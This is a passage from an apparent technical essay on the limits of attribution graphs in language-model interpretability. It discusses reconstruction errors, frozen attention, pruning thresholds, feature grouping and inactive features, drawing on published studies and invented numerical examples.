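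So reconstruction errors aren't just noise, and it would be rash to assume that they are peripheral. It is less certain how far the details apply to attribution graphs. For a transcoder, for example, the linear test would have to predict the error from the MLP's output rather than its input, because a feature the transcoder has missed is usually a nonlinear function of the input.

### Removing the error

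Before attribution graphs took their current form, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built graphs from autoencoder features and gave the reconstruction errors their own nodes. The paper studied how Pythia-70M, a very small model, chooses between verb forms such as "do" and "does" after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like".

They scored each circuit for faithfulness, which is the share of the model's performance that survives when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value over the dataset:

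faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form to the other. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is an empty circuit, in which everything is set to its average. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 3 for C, the faithfulness of C is 0.5.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so their readable account of the verb leaves out most of what produces it. The low score doesn't measure the harm that reconstruction errors do, because they set a high threshold for including nodes, to keep the number they had to label manageable, and their circuits can contain error nodes as well as features.

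Their removal experiments are more relevant. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and even large circuits could no longer reach full performance. Removing the errors for MLPs and attention did less damage. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so its error can include anything the features have missed up to that point, while an MLP's error covers only what that MLP added. The error nodes in attribution graphs are MLP errors, so the milder result is the better guide to them, though a graph has these nodes at every layer.

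Marks and colleagues also eliminated the model's performance by removing only a few features, even with all the errors left in place, so the errors alone could not do the task. Both findings can be true if the features indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, and the errors contain something later layers need in order to use that information.

Removing a reconstruction error can't show whether it is central, because the model may need the error to produce any sensible answer. Replacing the errors with their average partly solves this, since the average preserves whatever the sentences have in common. But it destroys anything that varies between sentences, which might be whether the subject is singular or merely which noun it is. The average may also fit badly with the features of a particular sentence.

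### Swapping the error

A better test is to replace the error with one from a contrasting prompt. For example, the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" call for "is" and "are". A researcher runs the model on "The teacher", keeps the features, and substitutes the error recorded on "The teachers". If the model still assigns "is" a higher probability than "are", the error was probably peripheral to the choice of verb. If "are" is now more probable, the error contained information that decided the answer.

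It helps to swap the features as well. The numbers in the following table are invented. A positive score means the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and a negative score means the reverse.

| Features from | Error from | Error peripheral | Error central | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher" | "The teacher" | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| "The teacher" | "The teachers" | −3 | +3 | −3 |
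| "The teachers" | "The teacher" | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| "The teachers" | "The teachers" | +4 | +4 | +4 |

In the last column, the verb changes only if the researcher swaps both the features and the error. Someone who swapped only the error would see the score move from −4 to −3 and wrongly conclude that the error hardly mattered.

The test also requires the researcher to hold features fixed only at the place where the error is swapped. If an error matters because it activates a feature two layers later, holding that later feature fixed will block the effect the test is meant to detect.

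Researchers have already run a version of this test. To decide which nodes belong in a circuit, Marks and colleagues estimate how the preference between two verb forms would change if one node, which can be an error node, took its value from the contrasting sentence. Running the model again for every node would take too long, so they use a linear estimate:

change ≈ (slope of m with respect to e) × (e′ − e)

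where e is the original error and e′ is the error from the other sentence. They found this estimate accurate for features and errors alike, except in the earliest parts of the model, where it was too low. For their experiments they used a more expensive version that takes the slope at ten points between e and e′.

However, they averaged the effects over many sentences because they wanted to find nodes that matter across a whole dataset. If an error pushed the model towards the right verb in half of the sentences and away from it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect would be zero, even though it might have decided the model's answer every time. Explaining a single answer requires measuring the error's effect on that prompt.

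Later work doesn't always rank the errors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies feature circuits to a 26-layer model with 425,984 autoencoder features. For each example, it scores only the 10,700 to 31,100 features that differ between two contrasting inputs, and the highest-scoring ones make up the circuit. The error is a separate term, so the ranking of features can't show when the important difference between the inputs is in the error.

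No published study seems to have run a full error swap on an attribution graph built with a cross-layer transcoder. Shi and colleagues also found no independent audit of how faithful such graphs are. The experiment looks feasible. Researchers would record the errors on two prompts of the same length, add the difference between them to the original model's MLP outputs, and let all later computation, including attention, run as usual.

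Any change in the answer might be a malfunction, because combining the features of one prompt with the error of another may give the model an input it never normally receives. Engels and colleagues describe a dispute about a similar effect. Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activations with autoencoder reconstructions damaged its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. In later studies by other researchers, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. Whether an error looks unusually harmful therefore depends on the kind of random change it is compared with.

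A suitable comparison for the swap is a third prompt that calls for the same answer as the original. If the model still prefers "is" with the error from "The student" but prefers "are" with the error from "The teachers", a mismatch between error and prompt is unlikely to explain the change, since both errors come from other prompts.

A harder problem is that the error depends on the features, because it is whatever they fail to reconstruct. Suppose a "plural" feature should have a strength of 10 on "The teachers" and the autoencoder gives it 9. The missing 1 goes into the error, and swapping that error into "The teacher" adds some plurality. The swap might change the verb even though the graph identified the right feature and only got its strength slightly wrong. Thresholds can have a similar effect. If a feature needs a strength of 3 to become active and reaches only 2.9, the whole 2.9 goes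 into the error. Before concluding that the graph lacks a concept, researchers should check how much of the swapped error lies along the directions of known features.

Researchers should also be wary when swapping the error at one layer changes nothing, since errors at neighbouring layers may compensate for one another, as parallel routes to an answer can. Swapping the errors at every layer together avoids this problem but shows less about where the information is.

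Even a clean result would show only that the error is central, not what the missing step is. In the refusal case, a good contrast would be a harmless request scrambled in the same way. If swapping in its errors made the model comply, we could conclude that the original errors reflected something harmful in the request, rather than just the scrambling. But the swap would replace almost everything the model had computed about the request, so we still wouldn't know whether the model had computed the meaning of the whole sentence or detected one word.

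### Why a low total error isn't enough

Even a small total error can hide the central step. Reconstruction scores measure how much of the variation in a model's activations the features account for, and a small part of that variation can decide the answer. Suppose a vector has a squared length of 100, of which the part that separates singular from plural contributes 4. A reconstruction that misses only that part has an error of 4%, but it has lost the information that determines the verb's form. Another reconstruction could have an error of 30%, all of it irrelevant to the verb, and still fully explain the choice.

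Something like this happens in real models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues divided a model's representation of a concept into two components: one built from a few directions chosen for their effect on what the model goes on to write, and the remainder. The first component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced it with that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

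The remainder in that experiment isn't a transcoder's error, and Shi and colleagues found no replication of the report, which used a proprietary model. But the experiment illustrates both possibilities, since the large remainder had little effect on the answer and a small component often changed it. If a transcoder missed that small component, its reconstruction could still look excellent.

An autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. Shi and colleagues report a test in which autoencoders were trained on data generated from 3,200 known directions and had the same number of features. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as one would expect in language, two common designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The test used artificial data and a strict standard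 for a match, but if real models are similar, the errors will tend to contain rare and specific things, which often separate one answer from another.

Errors harm predictions roughly in proportion to their size, on average over a large amount of ordinary text. We can't infer from this average why the model chose one word over another on a particular prompt, so it doesn't count against the previous point.

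Averages also hide the tokens on which reconstruction is worst. Engels and colleagues found that the tokens large autoencoders reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones small autoencoders do, so a lower average error doesn't mean those tokens are now reconstructed well. Someone who wants to explain a model's response to an unusual prompt needs to know the error on that prompt, at the steps that decide the answer.

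## When the central step lies in attention

A graph with no reconstruction error can still lack the central step. A model often gets its answer by reading from the right earlier token, and a graph with frozen attention doesn't show why the model read from that token. Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts where their graphs explain almost nothing because of this omission, and they report finding many more.

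### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines how much the current token draws on each earlier token. The output-value (OV) part determines what information the head copies from there. Write x(q) for the residual stream at the current token and x(p) for the residual stream at a token it can read from. Apart from a constant scale factor, the head computes

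score(q, p) = x(q) · M x(p)

A(q, p) = exp score(q, p) / Σ exp score(q, r)

output(q) = Σ A(q, p) V x(p)

M and V are learned matrices. In the second line, the sum runs over every token r that the current token can read from, so the attention weights A add up to 1. The first two lines are the QK part, and the matrix V in the third line is the OV part.

Now take a source feature s at token p and a target feature t at token q. For the route through one head, and leaving normalization aside, the edge between them is

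edge(s→t) = a(s) × A(q, p) × [e(t) · V d(s)]

Here a(s) is how active the source is, d(s) is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and e(t) is the direction the target responds to. The full edge is the sum over all such routes, including those that pass through several heads in a row. The formula contains V but not M, and the QK part appears only as the frozen number A(q, p).

Suppose that a(s) is 10, the term in square brackets is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, so the edge is 4. Suppose also that the weight would have been only 0.1 without certain features at the current token. The edge would then have been 0.5, so those features are responsible for 3.5 of the 4. The graph doesn't show this contribution, because it has no edges into an attention weight.

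### The repeated name

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A reader of the graph would come away with three claims:

1. Features for "Sally" were active at the earlier token "Sally".
2. They promoted features for saying "Sally" at the last token.
3. They also promoted the output "Sally" directly.

Nobody has given a reason to doubt these three claims. But "sad" and "visiting" were also in the prompt, and if the model had answered "sad", three matching claims about "sad" could have been true. The graph shows that the model drew on "Sally", but not why it drew on that word rather than another.

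The usual explanation is that "Sally" follows "Aunt" earlier in the prompt, and the prompt ends with "Aunt". An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. Ameisen and colleagues regard the failure as a kind of regression, because older methods had already explained this behaviour in models with two attention layers and no MLPs.

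### The correct year

In the second prompt, a user asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". Its graph supports these claims:

1. A feature that responds to tokens following "(b)" promoted "B".
2. The token "B" also promoted the answer by a direct path.
3. Features for saying "B" promoted it at the end.

These also seem to be true, but they describe how the model produced the letter once it had selected an option. They would be true whether the model retrieved the date, was biased towards the second option, or merely associated 1945 with war. If it had wrongly answered "C", its graph might have looked the same apart from the letters. They therefore don't show whether the model retrieved the answer or guessed it.

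Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers described their explanation of how the features led to "B" as largely conjecture.

In the refusal case, a reader could see that the graph was mostly error nodes. Freezing attention leaves no such sign in the graph and doesn't lower the replacement score. For a quasi-factivist, both graphs fail even though neither contains a false claim. The only falsehood is the reader's assumption that nothing left out would change the answer.

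### Whether attention was the crux

Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies in which attention was not the "crux" of the computation, and they suspect it is the crux for a wide variety of other prompts. Readers probably can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the graph alone, since both would produce the same sort of nodes and edges. Perturbation experiments in which the researchers held attention fixed could not reveal the difference either.

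The prompt can sometimes help show whether the central step lies in attention. In the Dallas case, suppose we want to explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt points to California, so attending less to "Dallas" would have weakened the Texas features without supplying California features in their place. The preference for Austin therefore depends mainly on what the heads copied, which the graph does show. In the multiple-choice case, a head could have copied any of the three letters in the prompt, so something had to select among them.

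This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a chosen contrast and on knowing what the prompt contains. It can also miss a word that acts only by redirecting attention, as "National" may do in the acronym prompt.

A better check would separate each edge into its factors. Suppose the path from the token "B" to the output "B" has an activity of 10, an attention weight of 0.8 and a copying factor of 0.5, while the matching path from "A" to "A" differs only in its attention weight, which is 0.1. The paths contribute 4 and 0.5, and the whole difference comes from attention. An ordinary graph shows only the products, summed over all heads, so a researcher would have to go back to the recorded attention patterns to find the weights. Even then, the check would show only that attention made the difference. Explaining why the weight is 0.8 requires the QK part.

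### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for this four months after the original paper. It relies on the fact that a score is a product of two vectors, one from each token. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each vector becomes a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

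score(q, p) = Σ a(i) a(j) [v(i) · M v(j)] + terms with a bias or an error

where i runs over the active features at the current token (the query side), j runs over those at the token it might read from (the key side), and v is a feature's vector. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With a hundred active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens, so the researchers list the largest first.

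To find which heads matter for a given edge, Kamath and colleagues also calculate a "head loading" for each head, which is the part of the edge that the head carries. This is impractical in a transcoder graph, where an edge can span many layers. If each layer has 10 heads and a path can go through one of them or bypass them all, there are 11 choices per layer and 11³ = 1,331 paths across three layers. They avoid this problem by allowing edges only between features in adjacent layers.

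The drawback is that their graphs no longer have transcoders in place of the MLPs, so the edges through MLPs are not exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. They tried two alternatives that add sparse features for the attention layers instead, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

### What the new graphs explain

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two steps missing from the old graph. At the first "Sally", some heads matched features for first names with features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads carried over the information that the name belonged to an aunt. At the end of the prompt, other heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, which led them to "Sally".

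To test the second step, they selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores. The information about "Sally" was still there to copy, but the model stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts instead. This shows that the match is central even for someone who only wants to know why the model said "Sally" rather than a name that isn't in the prompt. The old graph had seemed a possible answer to that question because "Sally" appears earlier in the text.

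The mechanism also differs slightly from the usual explanation. If the label "name of aunt or uncle" is accurate, a prompt ending in "Uncle" might also direct some attention to "Sally", which wouldn't follow from a match on the word "Aunt" itself. Kamath and colleagues don't report trying this.

In the multiple-choice case, they found heads that generally attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. Unlike the old graph, the new one shows that the model chose "B" because it had marked 1945 as correct.

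The next question is how the model had marked 1945 as correct. In the graph, these features appear to draw on others for 1945 as the end of the war and for the phrase "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further. This new gap is peripheral for a reader who only asks how the model got from the correct year to the letter, but still central for one who asks whether the model knew the date.

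Two of their other cases bear on whether readers can safely guess what frozen attention leaves out. In one, the model completes a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" with "grand". An earlier graph for this prompt had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", which seem to explain the answer. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited features for "opposite" on the query side of the heads that carry these edges, the model began to give French synonyms of "small". So attention was central to why the model said "large" rather than "small", but the earlier graph didn't show this. The researchers had suspected it but couldn't confirm it at the time.

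In the other case, the model says whether it is true that a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The difference lay largely in which heads carried the information, and a graph that adds up the heads can't show that. Kamath and colleagues had made the natural guess that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence for this. Someone who had filled the gap in the graph with that guess would probably have had a false belief at the centre of the explanation.

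### What pairs of features leave out

Attributing a score to pairs of features does not fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The following example uses invented numbers and a head that reads only from the three options.

| Contribution to the score | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "answer needed" with "answer option" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
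| "answer needed" with "correct answer" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| bias with "correct answer" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total score | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Attention weight | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

The largest contribution to B's score is 4, but A and C receive the same amount, so it has no effect on the weights. The two smaller terms account for the whole preference. A reader who looked only at the top of B's list would take the wrong pair to be central. Comparing the lists for all three options avoids the mistake, but Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such competition by hand.

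They also set aside the effect of position. If a story mentioned two aunts, the model should presumably favour the more recent one, but their account doesn't explain how. In many models, the matrix M changes with the distance between tokens, so part of the score depends on something that no feature represents.

Several heads often do the same job, which complicates the experiments. In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads, probably because later heads began to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. Freezing the attention of all other heads let them intervene on fewer than half as many. They name each head for its role on the prompt they are studying and don't expect it to have only that role on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining individual heads, which may help to check such names.

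### Sparse substitutes for attention layers

Researchers can replace the model's heads with simpler ones, much as transcoders replace MLPs, instead of analysing the original heads. One reason is that each head, like a neuron, may do parts of several jobs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that can move information between tokens through any mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. If the model spreads a single operation over several heads, the QK part of any one head may be a poor guide to that operation.

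These features take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't explain how the patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to train a complete substitute layer with many simple heads. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't solve the problems they had with training.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with a design called Lorsa. It replaces the 32 heads in each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000, of which 128 are active on any token. Each new head writes in only one direction, which makes its effect much easier to label. They recovered induction heads, including one specific to the word "you", whose function the smaller model Pythia-160M splits almost equally between two of its own heads.

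Lorsa simplifies copying more than the choice of where to read. Groups of its heads share the same QK part, and accuracy fell when He and colleagues tried to make that part smaller. In early attempts, they also failed to find Lorsa heads that prepare information for later heads to use in directing their attention. The "Aunt Sally" mechanism works this way, with one set of heads marking "Sally" as an aunt's name and another set attending to tokens with that mark.

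Researchers have since combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both kinds of layer. According to the page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software library from a group at Fudan University, the group introduced these "complete replacement models" in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, an online tool, lets anyone draw attribution graphs of this kind for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Attention has its own nodes in these graphs, and selecting one shows the pairs of features that contributed most to where it attends. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) illustrated the tool with the Dallas prompt when they announced it in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

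Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured edges without freezing attention in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They used both kinds of replacement on Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. To measure the effect of one feature on another, they removed the first and let the rest of the model run as usual, so their edges include effects on attention. However, an edge doesn't show whether a feature changed where a head read or what it copied. In one position, the model gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate only 28.8%. They tentatively traced this to the model overestimating the defensive importance of one of its pawns.

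A substitute layer also introduces a risk that frozen attention doesn't have. The attention weights in a frozen graph come from the model itself, whereas a Lorsa head computes new attention patterns after being trained to reproduce the layer's output. He and colleagues found that these patterns are not simply copies of the original ones. A graph built from such heads may therefore give a clear but wrong reason for the model's choice of 1945. For a quasi-factivist, the graph would then contain a false claim at the central step, where a frozen graph has an acknowledged gap.

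Kamath and colleagues face less of this risk because they decompose scores that the original heads computed, although the features and their labels can still be wrong. Others also prefer to work directly on the original model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the model's own QK matrices to identify what directs attention, and lists instability as a known drawback of learned substitutes such as Lorsa. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, but still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

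## Pruned edges, grouped features and inactive features

A central step can be missing from a graph even when the transcoder captured it and attention played no part in it. Researchers may have removed it to make the graph readable, merged it with other features, or given it the wrong label. If the step is a feature staying inactive, the graph omits it by default. Someone who knows what to look for can recover most of this, unlike the contents of an error node.

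### How pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph in two stages. They first rank the nodes by influence on the output, calculated from absolute edge weights as described earlier, and keep them from the top down until the kept nodes account for 80% of the sum. Then they recalculate the shares of input among the remaining nodes and give each edge a score:

score(s→t) = share of t's input that comes from s × influence of t on the output

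An edge scores highly if it supplies much of the input to a node that matters. Pruning keeps just enough of the highest-scoring edges to make up 98% of the total score.

At these settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. An edge remains only if both of its nodes do, so keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves roughly a hundredth of the edges. The second stage then removes about four fifths of the remaining edges, which together account for only 2% of the total score. This suggests that most edges in a graph are tiny.

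Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep important paths while making graphs small enough to read. To show how the threshold changes a graph, they pruned one graph at four node thresholds. The prompt for that graph was another made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
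|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here counts removed nodes as error. Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12. Completeness should fall faster per node as pruning continues if the ranking is good, but there is no obvious place to stop. Completeness also doesn't show whether any of those 28 nodes helped to explain why the model wrote "SG".

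### When a cut changes the explanation

Pruning edges is sometimes clearly harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for writing an initial D becomes active when its input is above 3, and that it receives 6 from one "Digital" feature and 0.05 from each of 40 weaker "Digital" features. Removing the 40 weak edges lowers its input from 8 to 6, so it would still be active. Because the removed edges came from the same word as the remaining one, a reader of the pruned graph would still learn that "Digital" promoted the D.

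Now suppose that "Austin" receives 8 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.05 from each of 40 Texas-related features. "Sacramento" also receives 8 from "say a capital" but nothing from the other 40. If we rank just these 41 features, "say a capital" accounts for exactly 80% of the influence on "Austin", so the default threshold keeps it and removes the rest. The pruned graph then contains none of the features that put "Austin" ahead of "Sacramento".

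Pruning can also remove a single feature of moderate influence. In Graph B from the earlier comparison, the Texas feature favours Austin over Sacramento. Its influence is 0.30, compared with 1.00 for "say Austin" and 0.70 each for "say a capital" and the word "capital". The influences of all six nodes add up to 3, and the top three supply 2.4, or 80%. Default pruning would therefore remove the Texas feature and leave a tidy graph about capitals.

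Absolute values cause a different problem, because a positive input and an equally large negative input count as two large contributions even though they cancel. Suppose "say Austin" receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from the Texas feature, and needs more than 1.5 to become active. Its total input is 2, so it is active. Without the Texas feature, which supplies half of that total, it would receive only 1 and stay off. By absolute values, however, the Texas feature's share is 1 out of 20, or 5%. Ameisen and colleagues mention the option of setting negative weights to zero instead, but that would raise the share only to 1 out of 11, about 9%, and the ranking would ignore inhibition altogether.

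Pruning can also keep a strong positive edge and remove the weak negative edges that counteract it. If a "say Houston" feature receives +6 from a feature for Texan cities and −0.2 from each of 20 others, its net input is 2. A graph without the 20 weak edges shows an input of 6, three times the true figure. Every edge in this graph is correct, but a reader will probably think the model came much closer to saying "Houston" than it did.

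A researcher can check all of these cases simply, because the inputs to a feature are added together. For each feature the explanation depends on, they can add up the removed edges, with their signs, and see whether the total could have moved the feature across its threshold. To explain why the model chose one word over another, they can compare how much the removed nodes contributed to each word. In the case of the 40 weak Texas features, this comparison would show that the removed nodes supplied all of Austin's lead. The published pruning algorithm doesn't include such a check, but the full graph contains all the data for it.

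### How much depends on the analyst's settings

If the thresholds are arbitrary, two careful researchers could publish rather different graphs of the same answer. Parekh (2026) measured this difference in *CIRCUS*, using short factual prompts (50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B). For each prompt, Parekh computed one full graph and pruned it with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. On average, two pruned versions of the same graph shared only about a third of their combined edges (0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama).

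That figure partly reflects the design. Parekh paired strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds and vice versa, so that each version would prune a different part of the graph. If both thresholds became stricter together, each version would contain the next, and the edges common to all of them would be those of the most heavily pruned graph, as Parekh acknowledges. Researchers who stay near the default settings will presumably agree more than the study suggests.

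Parekh proposes that researchers trust the edges that survive every setting. These "core" edges are about one-fortieth as numerous as the edges that appear in at least one version, but they carry about 81% of the total absolute edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. Of the other edges, those that appear in at least half of the versions are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

An edge that survives every pruning setting isn't necessarily central. In a test with 25 settings, the edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. Surviving every setting is therefore largely an indirect measure of influence, which is a poor guide to what matters for a particular question. The Texas feature in Graph B would drop out at the default setting, so none of its edges could survive every setting. Edges that survive only some settings are also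 hard to dismiss. In a run with three settings, 25,478 edges appeared in at least one version of the graph and only 625 appeared in all three, but about 6,200 of the edges that didn't appear in all three carried 45% of the influence. A setting chosen for convenience can therefore determine whether a reader sees nearly half of the influence.

The core does contain nodes the model uses. When Parekh transferred the core nodes' activity from one run of the model to another, the output shifted 57% as much as it did when all the nodes were transferred, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes. An earlier version of the paper also reports the test with a different method of corrupting the model's activity. With that method, the core nodes did better than random ones on only 12 of 20 prompts. Neither result shows that the edges outside the core are peripheral.

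The choice of transcoder could also change a graph, but Parekh leaves this to future work. Some evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained several autoencoders on the same small model, most of them differing only in their random starting point, and transferred graphs between them. A graph lost much of its content when each autoencoder counted only its own active features, and the lost content was on features just below the cutoff for being active. So when graphs from different training runs differ, it may often be because a feature narrowly missed the cutoff in one of them, which is less worrying than if the graphs showed different mechanisms.

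### What a group of features can hide

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues choose the groups to suit the claim they are making. They may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar words or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. No automatic clustering method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

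Grouping features can hide a difference that matters to the reader. Suppose a "Texas" group contributes 4 to "say Austin", with 3.5 coming from a feature for Texan cities and 0.5 from a feature for the state. The label will mislead someone who wants to know whether the model identified the state, because the state feature contributed very little. The diagram shows the group as one box with one label, so they can't see this.

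Real groups are also mixed. In the basketball example, the group for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. This seems harmless on a prompt about Jordan, where synergy doesn't come up. It would matter if a reader took the group as the model's general representation of Jordan.

Group labels can also suggest more generality than the features have. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that were active on some. A "say 'during'" group is fine for explaining one completion. But the graphs alone wouldn't support a claim that the model has a single mechanism for saying "during", because that claim would rest on the researchers' decision to group these features.

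Fixed rules can do some of this work. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) have a language model write a few short test prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. They record which words each feature responds to across these prompts, assign each feature one of four roles, and merge features that share a role and a name. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, their rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. An existing version made by hand has 21 features in five groups. The automatic version accounts for more of the computation, with a completeness score of 0.83 versus 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.53 versus 0.30.

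Birardi and Paulo tested whether the groups do what their labels suggest, using the matching prompt for each of the other 49 states. On each prompt, they suppressed that state's groups, activated the groups from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". It did for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the handmade ones. Handmade groups existed only for the Dallas graph, so both tests used automatic groups for the other state. Random features never led the model to answer "Austin". Features chosen only for their high influence did so for at most 6 states, even though their total influence was greater than that of the automatic groups.

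The two groupings differ enormously in size but have almost the same effect on the answer, so a group's exact boundaries seem peripheral to the question of which capital the model names. The poor result for high-influence features is further evidence that influence doesn't identify the steps that separate one answer from another.

These results use a generous measure of success. Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups at several strengths and counted a success if any worked, though they gave the random features the same advantage. The method also did less well in other tests, redirecting the answer in 73% of all pairs of states, 78% of pairs for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. Finding good groups for capitals therefore doesn't guarantee finding good groups for other facts.

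### Features that stayed inactive

Pruning and grouping start from features that were active on the prompt, but sometimes the explanation depends on an inactive feature. If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for one word on which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. A graph for the first answer can show Jordan features promoting basketball, but not why the model answered at all.

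Ameisen and colleagues report that features for known people and known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. In an example with invented numbers, a "can't answer" feature receives +6 from features that are active on any question and −8 from features for a known answer. Its total is −2, so it stays off and contributes nothing to the output. The graph therefore has no node for it and no edge for the −8. This omission doesn't lower the replacement score, because the influence that did reach the output may be fully traced.

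The researchers found this circuit by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and studying features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin but weak or inactive for Jordan. They then traced the inputs to these features on the Jordan prompt and found that features for known answers and known people inhibited them. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, apparently at random. Weakening the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model give uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

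Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

Whether the suppressed features are central depends on the contrast. They are most of the explanation of why the model said "basketball" rather than "I apologize", but they don't help to explain why it said "basketball" rather than "tennis", because neither alternative is an apology. They matter even more when the model makes something up. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. An ordinary graph might show why it guessed a paper about deep learning, but it is more interesting to ask why it guessed at all. It probably did so because it recognized his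 name, which partly suppressed the features that would have made it admit ignorance.

Paired prompts require researchers to guess the relevant contrast. Ameisen and colleagues regret this because it limits the freedom to explore a graph without a hypothesis. Comparing two prompts also misses any feature that is inactive on both. As an alternative, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

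That search might find many features. Li studied five pairs of public autoencoders, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one feature to zero in one layer changed which features were active in the next in 74% to 89% of cases. When this happened, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change, measured by squared size. A standard attribution graph is built on the assumption that the same features stay active, so it misses nearly all of this switching.

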